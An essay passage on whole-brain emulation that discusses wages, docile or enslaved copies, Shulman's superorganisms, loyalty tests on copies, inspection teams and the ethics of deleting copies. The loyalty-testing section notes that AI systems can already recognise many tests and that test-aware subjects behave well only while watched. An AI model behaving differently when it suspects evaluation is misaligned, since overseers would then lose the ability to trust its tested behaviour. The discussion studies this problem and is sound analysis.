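Economists have lately studied the same problem with artificial intelligence in mind. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work and that computing power will keep growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with food and energy. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. In the long run computers do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output becomes

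*Y* = *A* (*Q* + sum of CEU(*s*) × *H*(*s*) over all skills *s*)

*Q* is the economy's computing power, *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*, and CEU(*s*) is the computing power needed to replace one of them. *A* is the output from one unit of computing. A person with skill *s* now earns the value of the computing she saves, which is *A* × CEU(*s*). This is essentially the hardware term in Hanson's formula. Emulating Ruth is one way to replace her, so her wage can't exceed the cost of running her emulation.

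Restrepo finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero, but he proves that total wages never fall below their level before the change. Suppose some workers could move to a zone without the new machines and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, they would already have moved if that raised total output. So they must contribute, and earn, at least as much where they are as they would in the zone.

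The two models give different results for wages mainly because they rest on different assumptions about scarcity. In Restrepo's model, production needs only people and computing, and doubling both doubles output. In Hanson's model, doubling labour, computers and all other capital raises output by only about 70%, as if something else were in short supply. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if people in the separate zone have to compete with the machine economy for other finite resources. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also find that such resources can make the fall in wages worse. Humans and computers both need land and energy, so Restrepo's result protects workers less than it seems to. Landowners would gain from the shortage. Restrepo's guarantee also covers only total wages, so workers with particular skills could lose badly even if it held.

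Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts that wages would make up a larger share of world income, but it counts the wages of uploads, who would hand most of their pay to the owners of their hardware. Counting wages this way makes the prediction sound like the opposite of Restrepo's result.

Labour's share could also take a long time to disappear. Restrepo cites a figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the world's computing capacity, based on a 2023 estimate, and at least 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a brain. Eight billion brains would therefore have a combined capacity of at least 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 80,000 times that of the world's computers. Computing capacity has grown since 2023, but even if it were now 100 times larger, it would have to grow at least another 800-fold to match all human brains.

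Restrepo describes two ways the change could happen. If computing power is the constraint, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a job, each discovery can throw people out of work at once, and wages can drop suddenly. Hanson's 1994 scenario is sudden because he imagined that powerful computers would already be available when neuroscientists learned to model a brain. The estimated running costs of simple model neurons suggest that computing power might still be scarce at that point, which would give people more time to adjust.

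Human wages would hold up better if some essential work stayed human. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies to Restrepo with a model that combines cognitive work *X*_c and physical work *X*_p:

*Y* = *A* *X*_c^(1−β) *X*_p^β

If machines can never do an essential part of the physical work, labour's share settles at β. If β is 0.2, workers would always receive a fifth of output, and their wages would grow with the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck will be human checking of what machines produce. Both objections are weaker against uploads than against other machines, because an upload with a good robot body could do physical work, and an upload of Ruth could check a tax return as well as Ruth does.

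### Docile workers and slaves

Caplan's most sweeping objection is that the investors would pass over Ruth and copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says this would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong.

Hanson replies that working hours and obedience have already varied widely among humans. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries today put up with more open ranking and bossing than most foragers or farmers would have. These people are still similar enough for useful comparisons, and he expects the same of uploads who are somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. He thinks the extreme version is implausible. Caplan's objection may hold against much of what the book says on romance and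 friendship, but it strengthens the wage argument, because docile workers would accept lower pay. Hanson himself suggested in 2008 that the world might fill up with trillions of copies of a few very docile minds.

Caplan also expects the copies to be slaves. On Econlib (2016), he argues that an owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to find out how much they can do, and then threaten every other copy with pain for doing less. Hanson answers that threats of pain help only with routine physical work, and that torture doesn't get the best out of the world's most productive people. Caplan objects that research on motivation studies workers who can quit, and cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who succeeded under threat of execution. That single case doesn't separate the effect of fear from that of patriotism or privilege. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says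 he read up on the economics of slavery and found no reason to expect that all uploads would be slaves.

Hanson's other reply is that slavery yields little profit when free workers earn barely enough to live. This is true only near the bottom of his own wage range. If free uploads earned four times their hardware cost, an owner who paid only for the hardware could keep three-quarters of the wage, at least until competition between owners lowered the price of the work. Ownership of the copies may have little effect on what an employer pays for an hour of Ruth's time, but it could determine whether Ruth receives any of that money.

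### Bans and minimum wages

A government could keep wages up by limiting copies or setting a minimum wage. Hanson agrees that such laws could work where officials enforced them, but he expects employers to hide copies to get around them, and he thinks effective worldwide limits would require strong surveillance. A minimum wage would have to apply to hours of experience rather than clock hours, or an employer could evade a minimum of 15 times the hardware cost by running one copy 15 times faster.

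Copying uploads in secret would be difficult at first. An upload that draws 9 to 18 megawatts needs a power supply that inspectors could hardly miss, and even a place that welcomed uploads would need chips whose supply other governments could restrict. Evasion would become easier as the hardware improved.

Hanson's main reply is that places with few restrictions would outgrow the rest and soon dominate the world. That depends on how much faster they grew. Suppose a country with 1% of world output allows unlimited copying, while the others forbid it and keep growing at 4.3% a year. At the model's 45% annual growth, the country would match the others' combined output after about 11 years. If its economy doubled every month, this would take less than seven months. If uploads only doubled its growth rate, which is already more than Caplan expects, it would take more than a century, which would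 give other governments plenty of time to respond.

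## How would copying, deleting and restoring minds change cooperation and power?

The uploads in Hanson's economy mostly act in their own interest. A copy of Ruth takes a job because the pay makes her own life worth living. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of copies who would sacrifice themselves for their group, which he calls a superorganism. He argues that a superorganism would get more work out of each computer than independent uploads could, and that its members could trust one another more. He thinks competition might therefore give it control of most of the economy and perhaps the government.

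### A fresh worker for every task

People's output varies a lot over a day because they get tired, distracted or bored, and they produce nothing while asleep. An operator could replace a worn-out copy with a rested snapshot, as in the earlier example of Ruth's working week, but Shulman proposes a much shorter cycle. The operator starts each copy from a snapshot taken at Ruth's most productive moment, gives her one task, and deletes her as soon as she finishes, which frees the computer for the next copy.

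Suppose Ruth, an uploaded mind, works 12 hours a day at an average of 80% of her best, and sleeps and relaxes for the other 12. Her computer runs for all 24 hours but delivers the equivalent of only 9.6 hours of her best work. If it instead ran 24 copies of her in turn, each working for one hour at her best, it would deliver 2.5 times as much. The operator would delete each copy after its hour, which comes to 8,760 copies a year.

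Shulman thinks the gain could be severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects them to do most of the work in an economy of uploads, although whatever a spur learns is lost when she ends.

For a longer job, the operator could let Ruth read the client's accounts and get a night's sleep, then take a new snapshot and start copies from that. Without the sleep, every copy would begin tired from the reading. The cycle suits tax returns better than work in which each day builds on the last, such as winning a difficult client's trust.

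### Experiments on copies

Shulman expects larger gains from experiments. Teachers could train thousands of copies of Ruth in different ways, test them, and use the best one as the starting point for the next generation. The operator would delete the rest. Engineers could test changes to the brain model in the same way. Shulman thinks most of those changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

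If test scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies should score about 3.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Making a thousand times as many copies therefore raises the winner's lead over the average by only about half. Some of that lead is luck, and if luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the winner's real advantage is on average half as large as it looks. But the next generation would be copied from the winner, so the gains could accumulate over repeated rounds of selection.

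Some improvements might work on any upload, and competitors could copy those. Others might work only on Ruth's brain, and Shulman argues that the more common these are, the further ahead her group could get.

The group would also have to earn back the cost of its experiments. If the improved Ruths copied themselves without limit, they would soon drive their own wages down to the cost of the hardware. A company could sue people who made unlicensed copies, but Shulman expects the temptation to pirate a worker to be far greater than for any program today. A superorganism whose members shared its aims could limit how many copies it made.

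### Who would accept deletion?

Copying, deleting and restoring minds is much easier if the copies don't resist. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. Someone who agrees with Parfit about personal identity might regard losing a copy made that morning as no worse than forgetting a day. Others might value a cause more than their own survival. If a soldier is willing to die for her country, a hundred million copies of her might be willing to do the same, provided other copies survived to carry on her life's projects.

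An upload can more easily accept deletion for the sake of a copy made earlier or later than for one running at the same time. Ruth, a selfish upload, might care about her own future copies without those copies caring about each other. Shulman points out that she would want to change this, because if she cares equally about the two people she is about to become, she does best if they also care equally about each other. So even a selfish upload has a reason to train her copies to be unselfish towards one another.

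In the Oxford talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) compared superorganisms to the social insects. But worker bees inherit their loyalty, whereas human identical twins usually aren't ready to die for each other, even though they share all their genes. A group of uploads would have to find suitable people and then strengthen their loyalty by training. It might need only a few, since it could copy them.

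In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson suspects that such training would have side effects. He notes that evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams. Pushing human minds much further in that direction might make them worse at something else, such as adapting to new problems.

### Testing loyalty

An employer could test whether an uploaded treasurer is honest by starting 1,000 copies from one snapshot, putting each in a simulated office, and having a simulated stranger offer it a bribe. The employer couldn't repeat the same temptation a thousand times with a human treasurer.

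Suppose none of them takes it. If each copy had an independent probability *p* of giving in, the chance that all 1,000 would refuse is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the defection rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so 1,000 tests give a bound of about 0.3%. This is good evidence of honesty by human standards, but it may not be enough for a large organisation. If 10,000 officials are each offered one bribe, a rate of 0.3% means that 30 of them accept. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the employer would need about three million tests. At the rents estimated earlier for simple model neurons, even 1,000 one-hour tests would cost $22.5 million to $45 million.

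The calculation is valid only if the copies can't tell the test from reality. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explains that if those being tested know it, the disloyal behave as well as the loyal, and the result is worthless. A copy might notice a flaw in the simulated office or find the stranger's offer suspiciously convenient. She might also ask for something the testers can't easily fake, such as a conversation with an old friend. According to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, AI systems can already recognise many tests. Restoring a snapshot does remove one clue, because each copy believes nobody has offered her a bribe before.

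The 0.3% figure also holds only if the real bribe resembles the simulated ones. The real one might come after six months in the job, when Ruth's loyalties have changed, or take a form the testers never thought of, such as a threat to her daughter. A thief who stole her snapshot could also try a million different offers on copies of her until one worked, then make that offer to the real Ruth. The figure wouldn't apply in that case, because the thief would have deliberately picked an offer unlike the ones she refused.

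The testers would also have to vary the time of day, the stranger, the sum and the excuse from one test to the next. Copies from one snapshot who hear the same offer in identical rooms will tend to give the same answer, so 1,000 such runs might reveal little more than one. This similarity is dangerous after the tests as well, since an offer that corrupts one copy will probably corrupt the others.

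Shulman would combine staged temptations with direct inspection of the emulation's software, and would replace each copy after a short time so that her values couldn't drift. Hanson adds that tests can keep uploads honest even if they suspect one. In his scenario, uploads agree to spend time in simulations they can't recognise, so anyone in an unusual situation wonders whether it is real. Let *q* be the probability that a bribe is a test, *G* what Ruth gains from a real bribe and *L* what she loses if she falls for a fake one. If she is purely selfish, she refuses when

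*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

If testers stage 99 bribes for every real one, an upload who can't tell them apart refuses unless the real bribe is worth more than 99 times what she stands to lose. This makes her behave well without making her loyal, and it works only if she minds the penalty. If she accepts deletion, her employer might have to threaten to stop making copies of her altogether.

### Would copies cooperate with one another?

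Two copies of Ruth are working on related cases in separate rooms. Each can share her notes with the other or keep them. The table gives the hours of free time that each would earn:

| | Second copy shares | Second copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy shares** | 3 each | First 0, second 5 |
| **First copy keeps** | First 5, second 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy earns more by keeping her notes, whatever the other does. But if both keep their notes, each earns one hour instead of the three she would earn if neither did.

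If the copies are exact and their rooms are identical, both will make the same choice, so they can earn three hours each or one hour each, but neither can earn five. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives the first copy a reason to share, since her choice doesn't cause the second copy's. If she treats her choice as evidence of what the other will do, she should share.

The copies begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differ. Let *p* be the probability that the second copy makes the same choice as the first. The first copy can expect 3*p* hours if she shares and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) if she keeps her notes. Sharing is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. After a few weeks on different cases, the two might no longer be that likely to make the same choice.

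Shulman's superorganisms don't depend on this kind of prediction, because their members care about the same things. Suppose the first copy values an hour of the second copy's free time at *w* times an hour of her own. If the second copy shares her notes, sharing is worth 3 + 3*w* to the first and keeping is worth 5, so the first prefers to share if *w* is above two-thirds. If the second copy keeps her notes, the first prefers to share if *w* is above one-quarter. Copies with a *w* above two-thirds will therefore share whatever they expect the other to do.

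Competition for the same hardware is harder to resolve. Suppose only one of the two copies can keep running next month, and each values doing so at 10. If both offer to stop, the operator tosses a coin, which is worth 5 to each. If only one insists on staying, she stays. If both insist, they fight before the coin toss, and the value to each falls to 4. A copy who relies on prediction should now offer to stop only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. A copy who relies on concern for the other still has a reason to insist when the other gives way, unless *w* is 1. She must not mind which of them survives, which is the attitude Shulman's superorganisms require.

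Members of larger groups have less incentive to work for a shared benefit because each receives only a small part of it, as the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Suppose a copy gives up 1 unit of benefit to do an hour's work, which produces 5 units that 1,000 copies share equally. The worker gets back only 0.005 units. A selfish copy would leave the work to others, but a copy who counts the whole group's gain as her own would do it. Sotala concludes that identical minds with the same goals could cooperate perfectly without having to police each other.

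In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that shared values are not enough for cooperation and are hard to maintain. People who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. He also doesn't think that values sit in a small file that every part of a large system can share. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values tend to change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. For example, before the operator makes a copy, Ruth could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and will end when the copy can no longer pay her way.

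Hanson and Shulman agree that short-lived copies would do much of the work, but they disagree about whether those copies must be devoted to the group. A contract can bind even people with ordinary motives. But a copy might change her mind when she is due to be deleted, and someone would then have to enforce the contract by deleting a person who wanted to live. Even if someone had the right to do that, enforcement would take resources that a superorganism could save.

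### Clans and teams

In Hanson's scenario, all the copies of one original human form a clan. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name. If one descended from Ruth, people would talk about hiring "a Ruth", and each Ruth's reputation would depend on millions of other Ruths. Clan members trust each other more than identical twins do today. The clan therefore borrows money, bargains over wages, takes legal responsibility for its members and represents them in politics. It also tries to keep its members from arguing or competing with each other.

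These clans are much looser groups than superorganisms. A Ruth may trust the other Ruths and still want to live. Her trust in them might worry outsiders. A manager who hires from her own clan can pass over better candidates, and an expert may protect a fellow member by approving bad work. Hanson expects this to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, so firms and cities would need strong rules against it.

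Ruth might give most of her daily loyalty to her team. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, because colleagues who already work well with each other needn't spend time learning to. In common kinds of work, team members would start together, spend most of their free time together, and retire or end together. *Help Me Imagine* asks readers to picture themselves in a close community of fifty to a few hundred people that did so well that someone made a hundred exact copies of it five years ago. If Ruth lived in one of these communities, each of the other hundred would have its own copies of her, her lover and her tennis partner.

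Copying whole teams changes the prisoner's dilemma for their members. Suppose a team that includes Ruth and Tom is copied. The two Ruths may now compete for the same contract, while each Ruth and her teammate Tom know that both will lose their hardware if their team fails. Ruth's interests could then be closer to Tom's than to those of the other Ruth, even though the two Ruths share childhood memories.

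### Merging minds

If copies could merge after working apart, they would lose much less when the operator freed a computer. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) suggest how separate minds might become one. Cutting the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain appears to leave a patient with two separate minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola expect that joining two brains with enough connections would have the opposite effect. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections, whereas the implants of the time offered hundreds.

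A direct link would probably leave only one focus of attention, so two lawyers would become a single lawyer who knew twice as much but could still think about only one case at a time. To keep several trains of thought, Sotala and Valpola would use exocortices, the artificial extensions of the cortex described earlier:

1. The exocortex connects to the person's own cortex, and over months or years each learns what the other's signals mean.
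2. Memories gradually spread to the exocortex, much as the brain already moves long-term memories from the hippocampus to the cortex.
3. Engineers connect the exocortices of different people.
4. The combined system keeps the activity of each train of thought separate but stores everything in one shared set of synapses, so whatever one train of thought learns is available to the others.

The proposal assumes that the whole cortex uses variations of one general method. As evidence, Sotala and Valpola cite experiments on young animals in which surgeons routed signals from the eyes to the area that normally handles hearing, and that area learned to represent what the animal saw. The proposal also assumes that attention comes from competition between brain areas, in which the interpretation with the most support from neighbouring areas wins. An artificial area that followed the same rules could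 then take part. If both people were already uploads on one computer, engineers could add a connection between their brains as easily as one within a brain, though the two brains would still have to learn to use it.

Minds that share a set of synapses can learn together from the moment they connect, but sharing synapses doesn't solve the problem of recombining two Ruths who have already spent a week apart. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 1.0 in Monday's snapshot. In one copy it rises to 1.4 as she learns a new ruling, and in the other it falls to 0.6 as she learns a client's accounts. Averaging the two strengths gives 1.0, as does adding both changes to the original, so either method erases what both copies' learning did to that synapse. Addition would work if the two memories had altered entirely separate synapses, but a brain uses many of the same synapses for different memories. Nobody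 has a general method for separating and recombining such memories.

This failure limits superorganisms more than ordinary groups. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson considers a group that protects its shared values by allowing only brief copies of one central mind, Ruth. Ruth can't absorb what specialised copies have learned, so the group must use whichever version of her is best on average across tasks. That version may be much worse at each task than a Ruth who has spent years on it.

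Merging could still attract people who need to trust one another. Sotala and Valpola imagine one mind devoted to Finland's economic interests merging with another devoted to Sweden's. The combined mind would pursue both aims, and neither partner could break the agreement later because neither would exist separately. Choosing a partner would be risky, because an enemy could offer a mind with a deliberately hidden flaw. Even two sincere communists might merge and then find that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They might want to separate, and nobody knows whether they could.

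### Officials and inspectors

Governments have trouble getting their own officials to do as they should. Shulman suggests that a state could staff its army, police and civil service with copies made from tested snapshots, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its convictions changed. It could have one official for every resident. Such a state could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, limits on copying or a liberal constitution.

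Copying minds might also let investigators expose less private information. In Hanson's scenario, a police spur (a short-lived copy) reads someone's private files and reports only whether she found a crime. He also describes a "safe", a sealed computer that lets out a single bit of information. If a minister says that secret evidence justifies an emergency law, she and a sceptical member of parliament could each send a copy into the safe to discuss the evidence freely. Only a yes or no from the member's copy would come out. The member could give weight to the answer because she and that copy were the same person an hour earlier, but she would still have to trust that the evidence was real and that nobody had tampered with the safe.

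Shulman's plan for treaties uses similar methods. Suppose two hostile states agree not to develop a dangerous technology. The inspection teams contain copies from both governments, and every member sees the same sensor readings and can raise the alarm independently. Anyone can examine the software that protects the team. Messages to the outside are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them. Operators restore the inspectors to their saved states at regular intervals so they can't take military secrets home.

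Using inspectors who forget each visit would remove one of the main reasons for refusing inspections, that inspectors may be spies. It wouldn't reveal undeclared laboratories. Publishing the software also doesn't prove that the computer in a particular building is running it, and the government that owns the building may be able to feed the inspectors false readings. The inspectors could also miss a slow pattern of cheating unless they left sealed records for their successors.

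### Rulers and their copies

A dictator could use the same methods. Dictators today depend on many soldiers and officials, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup. A regime that could copy one reliable soldier a million times would have less reason to worry about either. Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among uploads. Such rulers could fill sensitive posts with their own copies and think faster than their rivals. A ruler running at 1,000 times normal speed would have about 2.7 years of her own time to prepare for each day.

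Using her own copies might be a mistake, though. If she seized power because she couldn't bear to serve anyone, her copies might feel the same. She would be safer with copies of a devoted follower, as long as no one else could obtain the snapshot. Near-identical soldiers would also share the same weaknesses, so an argument that turned one of them against the ruler might turn them all.

Death now limits how long anyone can rule. An uploaded ruler could keep saved copies of their mind in many places and be restored after an accident or assassination. Shulman warns that copying could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", which he counts as an existential risk because it could permanently destroy most of humanity's potential.

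A ruler who can't die may still become unfit to rule. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible within a few centuries of experience, even on perfect hardware. At 1,000 times normal speed, 300 years of experience takes less than four months. To stay in power longer, the ruler would have to run more slowly or hand over to a younger self restored from an old snapshot. Succession would still be a problem, because the older self might refuse to give up power and the younger one would know nothing of the intervening years.

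Hanson also doubts that any superorganism would grow large enough to rule the world. Families and firms share values more closely than nations do, and he sees little reason to think copying would do more than make the closely united groups somewhat larger. He expects politics to consist mainly of shifting coalitions of clans. His evidence comes from creatures that couldn't copy themselves, so it is a weak guide to those that can. But Shulman offers even less evidence that values would stay uniform across billions of copies doing different jobs. A dictator wouldn't need that much uniformity, because a reliable army and police force in one country might be enough to make his rule very hard to end.

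### Pressure on those who refuse

Some groups would presumably reject the deletion of copies on principle, but they might not be able to keep doing so if wages barely covered the cost of hardware. A rival that got 2.5 times as much work from each computer could pay more rent for it, and the other groups would lose their hardware without being attacked. Sotala and Valpola think that even a 0.1% advantage could be decisive, because every employer could copy the best worker rather than the second best.

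A government could forbid the methods, but it would still face competition from countries that allowed them. Forgoing the rested-snapshot cycle alone might not be fatal, because Shulman describes its gain as a one-time multiplication of output. Refusing to experiment on copies is more dangerous, since experiments can make each generation of workers better than the last. Competition might also lead groups to adopt changes that raised output but also raised the risk of insanity or altered values. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, warns that unchecked evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating the kinds of beings that people value.

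In Shulman's most alarming example, two powers each have weapons that can destroy the other completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. In a country of self-interested individuals, each person would face a 90% chance of death if the country attacked, whereas a superorganism would lose nine in ten of its copies and replace them once it had built new computers.

The loss would be more serious than this suggests. If the attacker also lost 90% of its factories and computers, its economy would have to double about 3.3 times to recover. That would take 53 years if it doubled every 16 years, five years at the 18-month doubling time of Hanson's growth model, and a little over three months if it doubled monthly. A third power might conquer the attacker in the meantime, and any humans living there would have no snapshots to be restored from. But a state that expected to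 recover in three months would be much harder to deter than any state today.

Shulman thinks superorganisms would have good reason to end this competition by agreement. Their joint inspection teams might allow them to form a "singleton", a single authority able to control evolutionary pressures worldwide. That would reduce the danger Bostrom describes but increase the danger of a world government with terrible values. Shulman therefore recommends choosing, testing and educating the first emulations very carefully, before competition changes them. If their operators keep restoring the same snapshots, the character of those first few people could shape armies and governments long after everyone who chose them has died.

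## What would be owed to a copy, and would deleting it be a killing?

If a superorganism ran each copy of Ruth for an hour and then deleted it, each of its computers would delete 8,760 copies a year. If uploads are conscious, that might be killing on an enormous scale, or it might be no worse than making someone forget 8,760 hours. The answer depends on what makes death bad for the person who dies.

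On the deprivation account, death is bad because the victim loses the good life they would otherwise have had. Jeff McMahan discounts that loss by how strongly the victim, at the time of death, is connected to the later self who would have enjoyed that life. He calls the result a time-relative interest. A newborn has no plans for its adult life, so on his account it loses less by dying than a 20-year-old does, although it loses more years. McMahan ties survival to the brain that sustains a mind, so his account needs some adapting to fit software. Bernard Williams argued that death harms people by frustrating their desires, especially those that give them a reason to go on living. On Parfit's view, a death is worse when more of the person's memories and character end with it.

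### Five cases

Suppose the uploaded Ruth would have 40 more good years if nobody interfered, and that the operator acts without asking her. In the first two cases, another Ruth is still running.

| Case | Deprivation | Time-relative interests | Frustrated desires | Parfit's continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy deleted after a minute | Loses 40 years | Loses 40 years, barely discounted | Desires about her own future | Loses a minute |
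| Copy deleted after ten years | Loses 40 years | Loses 40 years, barely discounted | Also ten years of separate plans | Loses ten years of memories and character |
| Copy paused | No loss if she restarts | No loss if she restarts | Only desires with a deadline | No loss if she restarts |
| Last snapshot erased, no Ruth running | Loses her chance of 40 years | Loses the same chance | Any desires she could still have fulfilled | Loses everything |
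| Ruth restored from a year-old snapshot | Loses nothing or 40 years, depending on who the restored Ruth is | Loses little, if her ties to the restored Ruth count | Desires formed that year | Loses a year |

The accounts differ most on the minute-old copy. McMahan's discount hardly applies to her, because she starts life with an adult's plans. On both his account and the deprivation account, her death is about as bad as any adult lawyer's. On his, it is also far worse than a newborn's. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe such minds as psychologically mature but chronologically young, with long potential lives and very short life expectancies. They argue that if dying young is a great misfortune for someone who could have lived long, these minds have an especially strong claim to resources that would keep them running.

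But a computer that keeps one copy running can't start the next. Over a year, 8,760 one-hour copies together live as many hours as one Ruth who runs continuously. If death is bad only because of the life it cuts off, the next copy gains the hours that each deleted copy loses. If death is also bad in itself, as Shulman and Bostrom allow it might be, running one-hour copies adds 8,760 harms and no extra life to make up for them.

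After ten years, deleting the copy is a serious loss on every account. She may have a husband and clients whom the other Ruth has never met. On Parfit's view there is no sharp line between deletion after a minute and deletion after a decade, so a law would have to set a cutoff. It should probably set it early, since protecting a copy too soon only wastes computer time, while protecting her too late could allow a life to be ended.

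Whether pausing a copy harms her depends on whether she is restarted. If the owner has a 2% chance each year of losing the file, through bankruptcy or carelessness, a copy paused for 50 years has only a 36% chance of waking. Pausing her with no restart date and no money set aside is close to deleting her.

Two people can share responsibility for killing an upload. Suppose an operator deletes the only running copy of Ruth but keeps one snapshot, which a clerk erases five years later. The operator can say he killed nobody because he could have restored her, and the clerk can say she only cleared some storage. If there was a 5% chance that anyone would restart Ruth, the clerk took away an expected two of the 40 years she could have lived, and most of the blame belongs to the operator. If another copy of Ruth is still running when the clerk erases the snapshot, nobody dies, but that copy no longer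 has a backup.

When the operator restores Ruth from a year-old snapshot, other people lose something too. If she met and married a man during that year, the restored Ruth will not know him.

How wrong it is to kill someone doesn't depend only on how much she loses by dying. A woman of 90 loses fewer years than a woman of 20, but killing either is legally murder. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, asks whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies remain, and whether people could respect its dignity while repeatedly deleting copies. Even if Parfit is right that a minute-old copy loses almost nothing, deleting her against her will may be wrong.

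### Can Ruth agree in advance?

In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares a short-lived task copy to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will stop her remembering it. Towards the end of the night, she can think either that she is about to die or that she will go on tomorrow without remembering the party. He predicts that uploads will take the second view because it helps them get along, not because it is philosophically correct.

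His example is a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. In fact, he made a thousand copies of himself every day. Each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. Over the 20 years, about 7.3 million copies ended after a single job. The surviving plumber is a poor judge of this arrangement because every copy starts work remembering that he has always continued to the next day, though 999 in every thousand will not.

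Before the operator makes a copy of Ruth, she can agree that the operator will delete it after an hour. Her agreement carries more weight than a stranger's would, because the copy remembers making it and still has nearly all the same reasons. But people can normally withdraw consent. A patient who signs a form on Monday can refuse the operation on Tuesday, and courts don't enforce contracts to be killed. An hour of work on a tax return would probably change the copy little, but ten years and a marriage would change it a great deal. The longer the copy lives, the more Ruth's promise resembles one that somebody else made on the copy's behalf.

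The copy should therefore make the final decision, and she needs an alternative to deletion. The operator could promise to pause any copy who objects. If her file takes 100 terabytes and disks cost $15 a terabyte, storing her costs $1,500, compared with at least $22,500 to run her for an hour at the rents estimated earlier. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest a cheaper method for AI systems: keep the starting state and a record of every input, so that someone can later recompute the final state exactly. An hour of sights and sounds at 10 megabits per second fills about 4.5 gigabytes and costs about seven cents to store. However, they also think that running a program twice produces twice as much experience. If so, restoring a copy who had a terrible hour would make her live through it again.

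### Choosing people who say yes

Employers would still look for the people who minded deletion least. Suppose one person in 10,000 would accept being deleted every hour without complaint, and investors make a million copies of her. If surveyed, all the workers would consent, but their answers would reflect only one person's opinion.

Consent gives permission, and it is usually also evidence that an arrangement suits the person who agrees to it. If investors select someone because she will agree, her permission remains mostly intact. A woman who has always thought that losing an hour doesn't matter is as entitled to her opinion as anyone else. But her agreement is no longer good evidence that the arrangement suits her, because the investors would have found someone to say yes however bad it was. Training or editing a copy until she agrees undermines the permission as well.

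Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should make a mind work without its informed consent if it can consent, but that consent isn't always enough, because given market demand, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also think people shouldn't make minds whose lives will probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad to exist. It could help to have outsiders who weren't selected for willingness examine what the copies' lives are actually like.

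The forum post *My attitude towards death* raises the possibility that, in a world with duplication, evolution could replace the wish for one's own survival with a wish for the survival of a copy. If that happened, later uploads might sincerely not mind deletion, and deleting them would do little harm on the frustrated-desires account. An employer could then escape blame by breeding out its workers' desire to live, which is a good reason not to rely on that account alone.

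### Minds with stronger claims than humans

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds might have stronger claims to resources than humans. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" if its moral status is higher than a human's. Super-patients are more controversial, because many people think nothing can have a higher moral status than a human. Super-beneficiaries resemble Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it.

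A digital mind might need little energy to run. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Designed minds might also be happier. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could remove that imbalance and leave out boredom. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could build a mind whose only wish is for someone to press a particular red button once. Ruth's upload could benefit from cheap hardware and extra speed, but she would still have human wishes and get bored.

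Digital minds could cause problems even for a government that isn't utilitarian. Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each of them a basic income of $20,000 a year, and 990 million digital residents then qualify. The same budget would give everyone $200 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind but not for a human.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They think this might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich, and a utilitarian would lose almost nothing. If total wealth grew 10,000-fold, 0.01% of it would equal all of today's wealth. With the 18-month doubling time of Hanson's growth model, that growth would take about 20 years. In a later paper, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that each person could have at least a quadrillionth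 of the resources in the reachable universe, which totals 0.0008% for eight billion people.

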